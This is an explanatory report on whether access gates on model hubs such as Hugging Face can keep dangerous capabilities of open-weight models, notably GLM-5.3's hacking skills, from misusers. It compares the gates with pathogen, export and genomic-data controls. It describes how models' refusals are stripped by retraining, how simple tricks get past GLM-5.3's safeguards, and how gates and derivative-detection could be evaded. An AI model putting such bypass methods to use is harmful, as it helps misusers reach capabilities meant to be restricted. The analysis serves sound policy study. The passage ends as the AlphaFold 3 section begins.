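# Can access gates on model hubs restrict dangerous AI capabilities?

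## Open model weights, model hubs and three older systems of control

Model hubs are websites that store trained AI models and let people download them, usually for free. Some models have an access gate, which requires visitors to accept a licence, fill in a form or wait for the publisher's approval before downloading. Downloadable models have become good at breaking into computers, and some may be able to help with biological weapons, so it matters whether gates could keep these abilities from people who would misuse them. Pathogen laboratories, exporters and medical data archives have worked under stricter access controls for decades, so they are a natural place to look for an answer.

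### What a download hands over

A trained model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one part of the model's network responds to another, and training repeatedly adjusts all of them to improve the outputs. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the weights hold what the model has learned through a very expensive process, and that anyone who has them can adapt the model. GLM-5.3, which the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) launched in August 2026, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At two bytes each, they take up 640 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external hard drive. Training a model like this takes a data centre, but copying it takes only an afternoon on a fast connection.

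An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download, whether or not a gate stands in the way. ("Open source" is a stricter term. It would also call for the training code and data, which many of these developers keep to themselves.)

The best-known hub is Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models. Each model sits in a repository, a folder that records every change to its files, along with a "model card" that describes the model's uses and limits. Common software libraries can fetch a model with a line or two of code. ModelScope, started by Alibaba, is a similar hub in China. Nearly anyone can open an account and upload, so hubs distribute users' altered versions of models as well as the originals. Most of this material is harmless, and popularity is a poor guide to which models are not. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in mid-2025, Özcan and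 colleagues found some about 400 times larger than others.

Most people use AI models through hosted access, without ever having the weights. They type into a website or an app, the model runs on a company's computers, and only the answer comes back. The company can therefore monitor and filter requests, ban accounts, repair broken safeguards, and switch the model off. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, lists these powers in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and concludes that a developer permanently loses them once it releases the weights.

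Someone with a downloaded copy of a model can run it on a private machine or rented processors, where the developer can't see what they do with it. They can also pass it on or retrain it. Retraining matters because developers create the main safeguard inside a model by training it to decline harmful requests. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that a few dozen training examples can undo the current methods in minutes, and versions stripped of their refusals already circulate on hubs. Some developers ship a separate content filter with the weights, but the user can leave it off.

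People want open weights for these same freedoms. A hospital can run the model without sending patient records to anyone. A company can build on it knowing that no supplier will change or retire it. Some safety research also needs the weights. Even the hacking skills have legitimate uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, to defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Any gate strict enough to stop an attacker will also delay some of these legitimate users.

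### How capable open-weight models are in late 2026

Dangerous capabilities here are those that would materially help someone cause mass harm, mainly in biology, chemistry and cyberattack. The evidence on cyberattack is by far the best, and it centres on GLM-5.3.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, then released them under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute them. In September 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a comparison of GLM-5.3 with their company's Mythos models, which are available only to selected organisations. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer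 and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic also found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in the finding, but others have come to similar conclusions.

When Firefox's developers fix a flaw in the browser, the fix becomes public some time before users receive the update, and a skilled attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases. It produced attacks that need only one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each.

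Longer operations still give open models trouble. The security firm Irregular set GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated attacks of many stages, and it completed three of them at least once. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. AISI saw the same pattern with GLM-5.2. On short tasks that each call for a single skill, the model matched closed models four months older. On a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the stamina for a long plan. (The simulated network had no defenders in it either, so a real one would be harder.)

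Z.ai's own figures fall in between. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws (84.5% to 83.8% on CyberGym) but well behind at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4% to 78.0% on ExploitBench). The gap on ExploitBench fits poorly with the near-tie that Anthropic found. Different tasks, and possibly different versions of Mythos, may explain the discrepancy.

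Several groups have used such results to estimate how many months an open model lags behind the best closed models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), did this for GLM-5.2 by identifying the closed model it most resembled. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has since given an estimate for GLM-5.3.

| Who measured | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
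|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber overall | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| NIST, as reported by AsiaOne | GLM-5.3 | Cyber overall | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber overall | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |

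CAISI finds that open models are closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, while Epoch AI finds the opposite, so it would be unwise to rely on either ordering. All of their estimates put open models between four and seven months behind. AISI had measured a cyber gap of six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025.

The gap also does not depend on one company. CAISI found that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights.

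Much less is known about biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it used for comparison, but this finding is about safeguards and doesn't show how much the model's answers would help. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. Other, specialised tools are trained on proteins or genomes rather than ordinary text. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter reports concern among biosecurity experts that some of these tools could make dangerous pathogens easier to engineer, and proposes stricter access for riskier tools. Lag behind closed models is the wrong measure for these tools, because academic groups build many of them and post the weights when they publish.

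### Three older systems of control

The United States controls dangerous pathogens and toxins through the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers several dozen "select agents", including the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and the poison ricin. A laboratory must register before it may possess, use or transfer any of them, though small amounts of toxins are exempt. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention run the programme jointly with an arm of the Department of Agriculture, which handles the agents that threaten crops and livestock. Congress first regulated transfers by statute in 1996, then extended the control to possession and use in the Bioterrorism Act of 2002, after someone had posted anthrax spores to senators and newsrooms. Synthetic DNA, from which a skilled laboratory can rebuild some viruses, has been controlled more loosely. Companies that make it to order screen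 their customers and the sequences they request, but in the United States this practice developed under government guidance, first issued in 2010, rather than under a statute.

Export control covers goods, software and technology with military uses, and "technology" includes information such as the instructions for making a controlled machine. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security handles items that also have civilian uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The State Department handles weapons and their technical data under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The US government made a similar distinction by nationality for AI in June 2026. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that it limited access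 to two hosted models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to citizens. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 a day later.

Genomic data needs protection because a genome can identify the person it came from, and their relatives, even after a study has removed the names. The main archive in the United States is the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH committees decide which researchers may have the sensitive, controlled-access data. The legal basis is mostly contract: volunteers consent to certain uses, NIH policy binds the scientists it funds to respect that consent, and each recipient's institution signs an agreement about how the data may be used. Stricter law came only in April 2025, when a Justice Department rule limiting bulk transfers of such data to China and five other countries took effect. A genome file is more like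 a file of model weights than a vial of anthrax is, since both files can be copied perfectly with almost no effort.

### What would count as restricting a capability

A gate should be judged by whether it excludes, delays or helps trace people who would misuse a model, since it can't be expected to stop all of them.

Exclusion means that some people never get the model. This is the aim when AISI suggests that developers check who their users are and grant access selectively. Exclusion is the hardest effect to achieve and the easiest to overstate, because it requires keeping people from the capability, not just from a particular file. If a person is refused at one gate and then downloads an equally capable model elsewhere, the gate has only delayed them by a few minutes.

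A gate delays people if they get the model later, or only with more money, effort or risk. The value of a delay depends on what others do with the time. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected defenders in April 2026, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before models of similar ability spread. A delay ends when a copy leaks or when someone releases an equally good model without a gate, whichever comes first. If open models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months, a gate on even the best model in the world delays access by about that long.

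Traceability means that someone can find out afterwards who got the model. It doesn't block access, but it may deter people who could lose their reputation or job, and it gives investigators a place to start. However, a gate's records identify only those who downloaded the file there, not anyone who later got a copy from them, for example on a hard drive.

The strength of each effect depends on who is trying to get through the gate. A casual misuser acts out of curiosity or a grudge, has little technical skill, and gives up at the first real obstacle. A moderately skilled misuser can install the software, rent processors and follow a guide to retraining, perhaps after a few years of work in computer security or biology. This person will readily lie on a form but will not spend months building a false identity. A determined misuser with resources is a state agency, a large criminal group or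 a well-funded terrorist organisation, and can set up a front company, bribe an insider or steal the file.

People with moderate skills probably gain the most from an open model. State agencies can already hire experts, and casual misusers may not be able to do much with the help they get. Özcan and colleagues cite a broad consensus in the January 2025 International AI Safety Report that future models will significantly help motivated people of average expertise with tasks ranging from creating new pathogens to automating cyberattacks. Cost will not stop this group either. An ordinary criminal can afford $1,000 for a working browser attack, and AISI estimates that one long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 costs about $46 to run.

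Terms of use alone do little to stop determined, well-resourced actors. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used them.

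## How a gate on a model hub works

Anyone can download a model from Hugging Face unless its publisher has gated it. Any publisher can turn on a gate in the model's settings, and publishers use gates for many purposes besides safety. Some gates require users to fill out long forms, but the gates check much less than the length of those forms suggests.

### From the switch to the download

A visitor who wants a gated model's files must log in to a Hugging Face account and agree, in a web browser, to share their username and email address with the publisher. According to *Gated models*, Hugging Face's guide to the feature, the publisher can add text boxes, tick boxes, a date field, a country menu, a list of options and a custom message. In the guide's sample form, the visitor gives a company, a country and an intended use (research, education or other), and promises not to use the model commercially.

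By default, Hugging Face approves requests automatically and gives the account access immediately. This is a click-through gate, because anyone who fills in the form gets the model, whatever they wrote. If the publisher chooses manual approval instead, the request goes onto a pending list, Hugging Face emails the publisher, and the visitor waits for an answer.

Despite the name, manual approval can be done by a script that the publisher sets up. Hugging Face mentions publishers who screen applicants on their own websites, or wait for a payment, and then have a program approve the matching accounts on the hub. Meta took applications on its own site when it first released Llama 2, one of its open-weight language models.

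An approved user can download the files by clicking on them. Software needs an access token, a string of characters that stands in for the user's password. Users create one in their account settings, and Hugging Face's *Accessing Private/Gated Models* recommends limiting it to reading files. Once the token is on the user's computer, the common software libraries download gated models as easily as ungated ones. The token links a download to an account, but it doesn't identify the person downloading, and a user can share it with someone else.

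Organisations that pay for Hugging Face's enterprise service can put one gate in front of a whole collection. According to Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, a single approval then opens every model and dataset in the collection, including any added later. This is convenient for a family of similar models, but it would be a bad way to control dangerous capabilities, because someone the publisher approved for a harmless model could later download a much more capable one without answering any new questions.

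### What the publisher can see and take back

The publisher can export a report of everyone who has asked for access. It gives each person's username, profile name and email address, along with the status and time of their request. Answers to any extra questions appear in the model's settings. The report doesn't show whether a person downloaded the model, so it may list many more people than took the files from the hub.

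Publishers can reject a user at any time and without warning, even one whom the hub approved automatically. The user then sees a notice of the rejection and can't request access again from that account. A milder option, "cancel", moves the user back to the pending list. A rejected user can't download the files again or get an updated version from the hub, but can keep any files already downloaded and go on running the model.

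Hugging Face grants access only to individuals, not to organisations. It gives no reason, but the explanation may be technical, since the email address and the token both belong to a personal account. Ten colleagues who want a model must each request access, but one of them can download it and put it on a shared drive for the others. The rule also means that no employer or university vouches for the user, whereas an institution has to sign for anyone who receives controlled-access genomic data.

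### Who checks the answers

Meta's SAM 3.1, a model that finds and outlines objects in images and video, has one of the more demanding forms on the hub. The form collects the user's name, date of birth, country, affiliation and job title, detects their location from their internet connection, and requires them to accept the licence. The model isn't dangerous in the sense used here, but its gate shows how much a publisher can ask for. The table covers these items along with the other common ones.

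| What the gate collects | Who checks it | What a false answer could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Username and email address | The hub takes them from the account, but the gate doesn't match them to a real person | Access through that account |
| Name and date of birth | Nobody at a click-through gate; the publisher, if it wants to, at a manual gate | Refusal, or loss of access later |
| Country | As for the name, though the publisher can compare it with the location of the connection | Refusal, or loss of access later |
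| Location of the connection | Software reads it automatically | Refusal, if the publisher notices the disguise |
| Affiliation and job title | As for the name | Refusal, or loss of access later |
| Intended use | The publisher can judge whether it sounds plausible, but nobody can confirm it in advance | Refusal, or loss of the licence if the real use breaks its terms |
| Acceptance of the licence | Software checks that the user ticked the box | Loss of the licence if the user breaks its terms |

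Hugging Face doesn't describe any checks of its own on the information users type in. Users don't type in their location, but they can easily disguise it with a virtual private network (VPN), a cheap service that routes their connection through another country.

The penalties are also mild. Meta's *Request Access to Llama Models*, on the company's own website, asks for full legal names and tells applicants to avoid acronyms and special characters. Applicants who ignore these instructions may lose access to "any models". A similar warning on a test page that Meta keeps on the hub adds that applicants cannot edit the form after submitting it. These rules could penalize an honest student who abbreviates their university's name but not a liar who types a real university's name in full.

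Meta can also terminate a user's Llama licence if they break any of its terms. This matters to a company that has built a product on Llama, but much less to someone who is planning a cyberattack and will run the model in private. If that person is caught lying on the form, they will probably just have to open another account or look for the model elsewhere.

### Meta's manual gates in practice

There is little public evidence of how publishers decide on manual requests. Most of it is complaints from people Meta refused, each describing a single case from the applicant's side. Successful applicants have little reason to post about theirs.

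In the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user reported that Meta had refused them access on Hugging Face after they had already obtained the same model from Meta's website. Someone replied that Meta's employees make these decisions without Hugging Face's intervention, and that other models were available. In *Meta LLaMA model access granted but still restricted on Hugging Face*, Shao reported that Meta had approved the request on its own site but the models stayed closed on the hub. A reply suggested that the two systems work independently. If they do, an applicant needs to get through only the more lenient one, and the user refused Llama 3.3 on Hugging Face already had the model.

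Refusals often come without an explanation. A publisher that processes requests by script can attach a reason of up to 200 characters, but doesn't have to. One user started the thread *Hugging Face Gated Community* after Meta denied their request for a Llama 3.2 model, "reason unknown". They wanted to know why so that they could choose an alternative.

The discussion pages for SAM 3.1, which Meta released in March 2026 according to its *SAM 3*, contain several appeals. One, *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*, comes from liangzi001, a developer in China who wanted the model for making 3D game-style characters and props. After being refused without a stated reason, the developer added a name and a public project page to their profile so that Meta could verify them. They then found that the hub wouldn't accept a corrected application from a rejected account, so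 they could only post a public message and hope that someone at Meta read it.

Other applicants ran into the same wall:

- An independent researcher working on industrial inspection, landrock0720, in *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*, asked for a chance to correct anything incomplete.
- A robotics researcher at the Harbin Institute of Technology, hallowheart, in *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, asked whether Meta needed more information.
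- An applicant studying cities with drones, cgjiahui, in *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*, also saw no reason for the refusal.
- The co-founder of an Australian company, chris16482, in *Access request review for SAM 3.1 gated repository*, hadn't received a refusal but was still waiting for a decision.

In *Request to reset rejected SAM3 access status*, wayflower, a Peking University student, found their account marked as rejected for SAM 3, the earlier version, and said they had never knowingly applied. A group gate could cause this, because one refusal covers every model in the collection.

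Some users suspect that Meta approves or refuses requests based on nationality or affiliation. One thread in the SAM 3 discussions on Hugging Face is titled "Instant approval achieved merely by switching affiliation to a US university" and has 27 thumbs-up from other users. In the title of another, a user writes in Chinese that Chinese users get refused. Neither title proves anything about Meta's rules. But if the first user's account is accurate, Meta relied on an affiliation it hadn't verified, and the speed of the approval suggests that it was automated. Someone who wanted to misuse the model could change their stated affiliation in seconds too.

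These complaints don't show that Meta refuses most people. Many people clearly got access, since the page for SAM 3.1 recorded 79,176 downloads in one month in the summer of 2026. The figure doesn't give a refusal rate, because one person can account for many downloads. Those who didn't get access could find an ungated copy on the same hub, Æmotion Studio's *SAM 3.1*, which was published so that users could skip the form.

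Access is a common subject of discussion for other models too. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on Hugging Face, counted 85 about permission to use a model, compared with 43 about documentation. The gate causes legitimate users some delay and annoyance. The complaints cannot show whether Meta's gate has ever stopped a dangerous user, because someone who lied successfully to get access would have had no reason to complain.

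### Why publishers use gates

Developers often use a gate to record that users have accepted certain terms. Hugging Face noted when Llama 4 came out that users must accept Meta's licence before they can download it. Apertus 1.5, a family of models with openly available weights and training data, also has a gate, which records agreement to an acceptable-use policy, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). However, its weights are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to pass them on, so someone who gets a copy from another user may never see the gate or agree to the policy.

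Gates can also enforce regional limits. Hugging Face lets publishers block users in the European Union, but only on models that already have a gate. The setting relies on the user's internet address, while a licence may use different criteria. Meta, for example, doesn't license its multimodal Llama models (which handle both images and text) to companies or individuals based in the EU. But Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says that someone who lives in the EU and works for an American company may use them for that job. A block based on internet addresses would stop this person if they were working in Berlin, and would let in an employee of a French company who was visiting New York.

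Hugging Face describes early access to research models, before a wider release, as a common use of gates. Manual approval probably works best here, because a research team can recognise the names of its collaborators. A gate also gives the publisher a contact list, which can be used to announce new versions, warn users about a fault or find customers. Hugging Face's *Organizations* recommends access requests to organisations that need, for licensing or privacy reasons, to track who uses a model or dataset.

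Safety is one of these purposes, but not the main one. The sample message in Hugging Face's guide has users agree not to run experiments that harm human subjects, and Meta presents its licence restrictions partly as a way to encourage responsible use. Most of the other purposes don't require anyone to check the answers on the form. A company that wants to show that a customer accepted its licence needs only a record of the click, and it loses little if a few people on its mailing list gave false job titles. A publisher trying to keep dangerous capabilities from criminals needs true answers, but it starts with the same form and automatic approval as everyone else.

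### How common gates are

The best figures come from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used the company's internal records to study 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. They found that gated models made up about 3.6% of downloads in 2025. Models whose gates only asked users to accept conditions accounted for 2.4%, and models whose gates also required users to share information accounted for 1.2%.

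Those percentages come from a sample of models that made up 49.6% of the 2.2 billion downloads. The full dataset covers 851,000 models, too many to inspect by hand, so the researchers took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Many models stayed popular for months, so the sample contained 2,875 different ones. Trained annotators visited each model's page and recorded whether it had a gate. The other half of downloads, spread over hundreds of thousands of less popular models, could have a higher or lower share of gates. Specialised biological tools, where a gate might matter most, are probably in that unexamined half because few people need them.

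Longpre and colleagues conclude that gating is increasing. It was almost absent in 2022, and each kind of gate accounted for a larger share of downloads in 2025 than in the earlier years taken together. But the share for gates that require only acceptance fell from 3.3% in 2024 to 2.4% in 2025.

The data are limited as evidence about safety for three reasons. First, the annotators didn't record whether approval was automatic or manual, so the share of downloads for which someone decided whether to grant access is unknown. It can't exceed 3.6% in this sample, and is probably a good deal lower because automatic approval is the default. Second, counting downloads may understate how many models have gates, because a gate's form puts some people off and its token requirement blocks some automated software. Third, the records end a year before GLM-5.3 came out, so they don't show how publishers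 have treated the most capable hacking models.

Other hubs may ask for less than Hugging Face, whose simplest gate collects a username and email address. ModelScope, a Chinese hub, told users in 2024 that they could download most of its models without registering an account, though it may let publishers restrict particular models. Publishers also distribute their models through many services. Meta lists Amazon, Microsoft, Google and more than half a dozen other companies that host or distribute Llama, and notes that each may set additional terms.

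## Copies, modified versions and substitutes

A gate on Hugging Face controls downloads from one page, and a user can get around it without hacking anything or lying on the form. They can find an exact copy of the files elsewhere, as people could when Meta refused them access to SAM 3.1. They can download a derivative that someone made by retraining, compressing or merging the original and then posted without the gate. Or they can use a different model that does the same job. The publisher has some legal control over copies and derivatives, but none over a rival's model.

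### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama language models, on 24 February 2023. It came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights by filling in a form. Meta decided case by case, and the licence prohibited commercial use. These formal access rules were stricter than those of most gated models on Hugging Face today.

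Meta's access gate for LLaMA held for a week, until an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the model's weights on 3 March. A torrent distributes a file without a central server, because everyone who downloads it also passes pieces of it to others. Somebody then proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to reduce Meta's bandwidth use.

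Meta kept approving applicants and sent takedown notices to Hugging Face and GitHub, where users had posted copies of the weights or tools for downloading them. Those sites could comply, but the torrent had no operator to receive a notice. Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published free software that ran the smallest LLaMA on a laptop, so people who had the weights didn't need special hardware to use that model.

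The simplest explanation for the leak is that someone with approved access shared the files. A break-in is unlikely, though nobody has publicly identified who leaked them.

Some researchers respected the gate. The group behind Vicuna, a chatbot made by retraining LLaMA, at first published only the differences between its weights and Meta's. To rebuild Vicuna, a user had to add these differences to the original weights, which they were supposed to get from Meta. This did little to restrict access, because the differences worked just as well with a leaked copy of LLaMA.

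In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use, and later versions followed on similar terms. How much the leak influenced this is unclear, since Meta had released other models openly before and had commercial reasons to compete with OpenAI.

### Why a culture is harder to spread than a file

The ability to multiply can't be what makes model weights harder to control than a select agent, because pathogens multiply too. Many bacteria can double in number within an hour, so someone who stole a drop of a culture might soon have as much of it as the laboratory did. The usual explanation for failures like this, that files copy freely and physical goods do not, is therefore true of centrifuges but not of pathogens.

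Copying a pathogen takes more work than copying a model file. Growing a culture requires equipment, suitable conditions and some training, and viruses grow only inside living cells. Cultures also die in storage, pick up contaminants and mutate, and some pathogens weaken as laboratories grow them repeatedly. A copied file is identical to the original, and the recipient can confirm this by computing a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file does. A culture can also infect the person handling it, which discourages casual sharing.

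How easily something can be sent probably matters more than how easily it can be copied. To pass on a culture, someone has to pack it, keep it alive and get it past couriers, and perhaps customs, to one recipient. Someone leaking a model can post a torrent once, and anyone in any country can then download it.

A single leak of the weights ends a gate's control over them, which limits how many people the gate can safely admit. Suppose, for illustration, that each approved user has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights within a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 2% with 20 users, 63% with 1,000, and nearly 100% with 10,000. The same arithmetic applies to laboratories that hold anthrax, but a single leak there doesn't end control of the material.

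Part of the difference is legal. An unregistered person who knowingly possesses a select agent generally commits a crime, however they got it, so the control extends to every copy. People who downloaded the leaked LLaMA faced little legal risk beyond a claim from Meta. A legislature could make it a crime to possess certain weights, but the police would then have to find the files on private computers.

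A pathogen's genome sequence is the part of it most like a model. Scientists have published the sequences of many controlled pathogens, and nobody can recall those files. The remaining control is over turning a sequence into physical DNA, which is why DNA companies screen their orders. Running a model also takes physical hardware, but processors are ordinary goods that almost anyone can rent, and rental companies don't normally check which models their customers run.

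### Repackaged and retrained versions

The files that a developer publishes often don't suit the user's computer, so other people repackage them. Some shrink the model by rounding its weights, which is called quantisation and usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. Rounding each of GLM-5.3's weights to half a byte, for example, shrinks the model from 640 gigabytes to about 160. Other repackagers convert models into the format that a particular program needs.

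Repackaged models now make up a large share of downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that quantised models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Three groups that specialise in repackaging, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025. That figure covers only models created within that year, because automated software keeps downloading older models that hardly anyone uses. lmstudio-community alone had 16.4% of downloads, more than the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen combined. At least four of the ten most downloaded models had names marking them as conversions of somebody else's work.

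These figures show how common repackaging is, but not how often it gets around a gate. Gated models account for few downloads, so most repackaged models probably came from originals that anyone could download. However, one of the four conversions was a compressed version of Llama 3.2, which Meta gates, and it accounted for 1% of downloads. The ranking doesn't record whether this version was also gated.

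The repackager didn't have to add a gate. Meta's licence lets users redistribute Llama and its derivatives if they pass on the licence and meet some other conditions, but adding a gate isn't one of them. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh, 2025) points out that Hugging Face doesn't require direct copies or retrained versions to keep the original's gate, which makes gates easy to circumvent.

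Retraining a small model is cheap. Iofinova and colleagues, who worry about fraudsters imitating a particular person's writing, describe how to train a model with 8 billion weights to do this in a few hours on a graphics card that costs about $1,200. Training on around 75 of the person's emails was enough for more than half of the imitations to pass as genuine with human judges. Iofinova and colleagues also warn that retraining a model for one purpose may accidentally break its safeguards.

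Many uploaders deliberately remove models' safeguards. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as modified to remove refusals, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). That is about 0.3% of the hub's models. The count relies on uploaders' own tags, so it misses untagged models with their refusals removed, and it may include many versions of the same original. Many of the models are probably too weak to help with a serious attack.

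GLM-5.3 isn't a weak model, and versions with its restrictions removed have appeared since that count. Stokel-Walker reports that when Anthropic's researchers removed the restrictions, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. The uploader of one modified version claims it refuses just 7.5% of harmful requests. That version has a click-through gate, which Z.ai didn't put on the original, but the gate is unlikely to deter a criminal.

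People disagree about how much these uploads matter. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". A model without refusals isn't necessarily meant for crime, and some security researchers need one that will discuss attacks. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but distinguishes that from offering the result to everyone. Woodward's point matters more for gates. If only the original has a gate, the more dangerous version is easier to get, and it saves work for people with little skill or patience, whom a gate has the best chance of stopping.

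### Making the gate follow the model

Iofinova and colleagues want hubs to apply a model's gate to its derivatives too. They suggest that hubs automatically compare models to find those derived from gated ones, and perhaps also put a hidden mark in each downloaded copy. They describe their proposals as somewhat speculative and haven't tested either technique.

An exact copy is easy to find because its checksum matches the original's. A derivative has a different checksum, but its weights usually stay close to its parent's because retraining tends to change them only slightly. A hub could compute the cosine similarity of two models' weights, which measures how closely two lists of numbers follow the same pattern. A retrained or quantised copy would normally score close to 1 against its parent, while two models that different companies had trained from scratch would score close to 0.

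To detect copies and modified versions of gated models, the hub would have to compare every upload with every gated model and know which models descend from which. Hugging Face's records often lack information about descent, which is one reason Longpre and colleagues hired annotators. This information matters because gated models can be related to ungated ones. If a company retrained an ungated Qwen model and gated the result, many harmless Qwen derivatives would look similar to it. The hub would have to establish that they came from the ungated original and not from the gated version.

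The hub would also need to decide how to treat models under permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, and who would approve access requests for derivatives that inherit a gate from the original model. If the original publisher had to approve every request, its workload could become unmanageable. If each uploader approved requests instead, a person who had removed a model's refusals would decide who could download it.

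Some people would try to evade the comparison. They could rearrange a model's internal parts without changing its behaviour, which would get past a simple comparison, although a better one could undo the rearrangement. They could also train a new model to imitate the gated model's answers, a method called distillation, and the new model's weights need not resemble the original's. Or they could encrypt the files or use a hub that doesn't make comparisons. The technique would therefore work best on repackagers who aren't trying to hide anything, which would still be useful because a few well-known repackagers account for so many downloads.

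A hidden mark would help only after a leak. The hub would change some of the weights by amounts too small to affect the model's answers, in a different pattern for each download. If a copy turned up on a torrent, the publisher could compare it with the original and identify the account that downloaded it. Twenty binary digits are enough to tell a million downloads apart, so the pattern could be short, and the hub could repeat it many times across the file.

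Marking would complicate distribution. A hub can currently store one version of a file, send it to everyone and publish one checksum for it. With marking, it would have to prepare part of the file separately for each user and give each user a different checksum.

The mark would also have to survive changes to the file. Quantisation, which rounds the weights, might erase the mark, and retraining might weaken it. Two users could compare their copies, find where they differ and scramble those places. Engineers can design marks that resist such changes to some extent, but someone would have to show that they still work after the compression and retraining that are routine on hubs.

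Even an intact mark identifies only an account, and the details behind the account may be false. A mark might have been more useful in the LLaMA case, because Meta had reviewed applications from researchers who gave an affiliation. Meta could have used it to find out whom to question, and knowing about it might have deterred the leaker, but it wouldn't have got the weights back.

The NIH has tried to extend an access gate to derivatives through rules instead of software. Researchers with approved access to its genomic data may train generative AI models on the data if the NIH has approved that use. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (NIH, 2025) classifies the resulting model, including its weights, as a derivative of the data. The researchers may share the model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and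 they may not keep it after the project closes, though they can ask to renew the project. The concern is privacy, since a model may memorise parts of its training data and later reveal them. The NIH described the restriction as a temporary pause in a related notice and has promised guidance on sharing such models.

This approach avoids the problem of detecting similar weights, because the rule depends on how someone made the model. Researchers also have some incentive to comply, because those who break the rules risk losing access to data they need for their careers.

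A publisher could write similar terms into a model licence. Anyone who made a derivative could share it only with people the publisher had approved, and would have to delete it by an agreed date. But the publisher would need to know who its users were and have an institution to hold responsible for each of them, as the NIH does. In a draft policy from December, NIH (2025) says it doesn't regard a repository as controlled-access if it requires only registration. By that standard, a click-through gate would probably not count as controlled access.

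The NIH's rule also has weaknesses that a model licence would share. The agency can't easily tell whether a researcher has deleted every copy of a file, and someone who gets a model from a rule-breaker hasn't signed any agreement. The draft policy cites a recommendation from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the NIH monitor researchers' compliance proactively and comprehensively.

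Requiring developers to delete a model also hurts science, because other researchers can't check its results. AMIA (2026), a professional association for health informatics, urged the NIH to support reproducible AI development within controlled-access environments. Such environments would let more researchers work with a model without letting it spread.

### AlphaFold 3 and its substitutes

Marks and licence terms do not help against a model that someone else has trained from scratch. Such a substitute can appear quickly, as happened with AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes that proteins form with DNA, drugs and other molecules. These predictions are useful for designing medicines.

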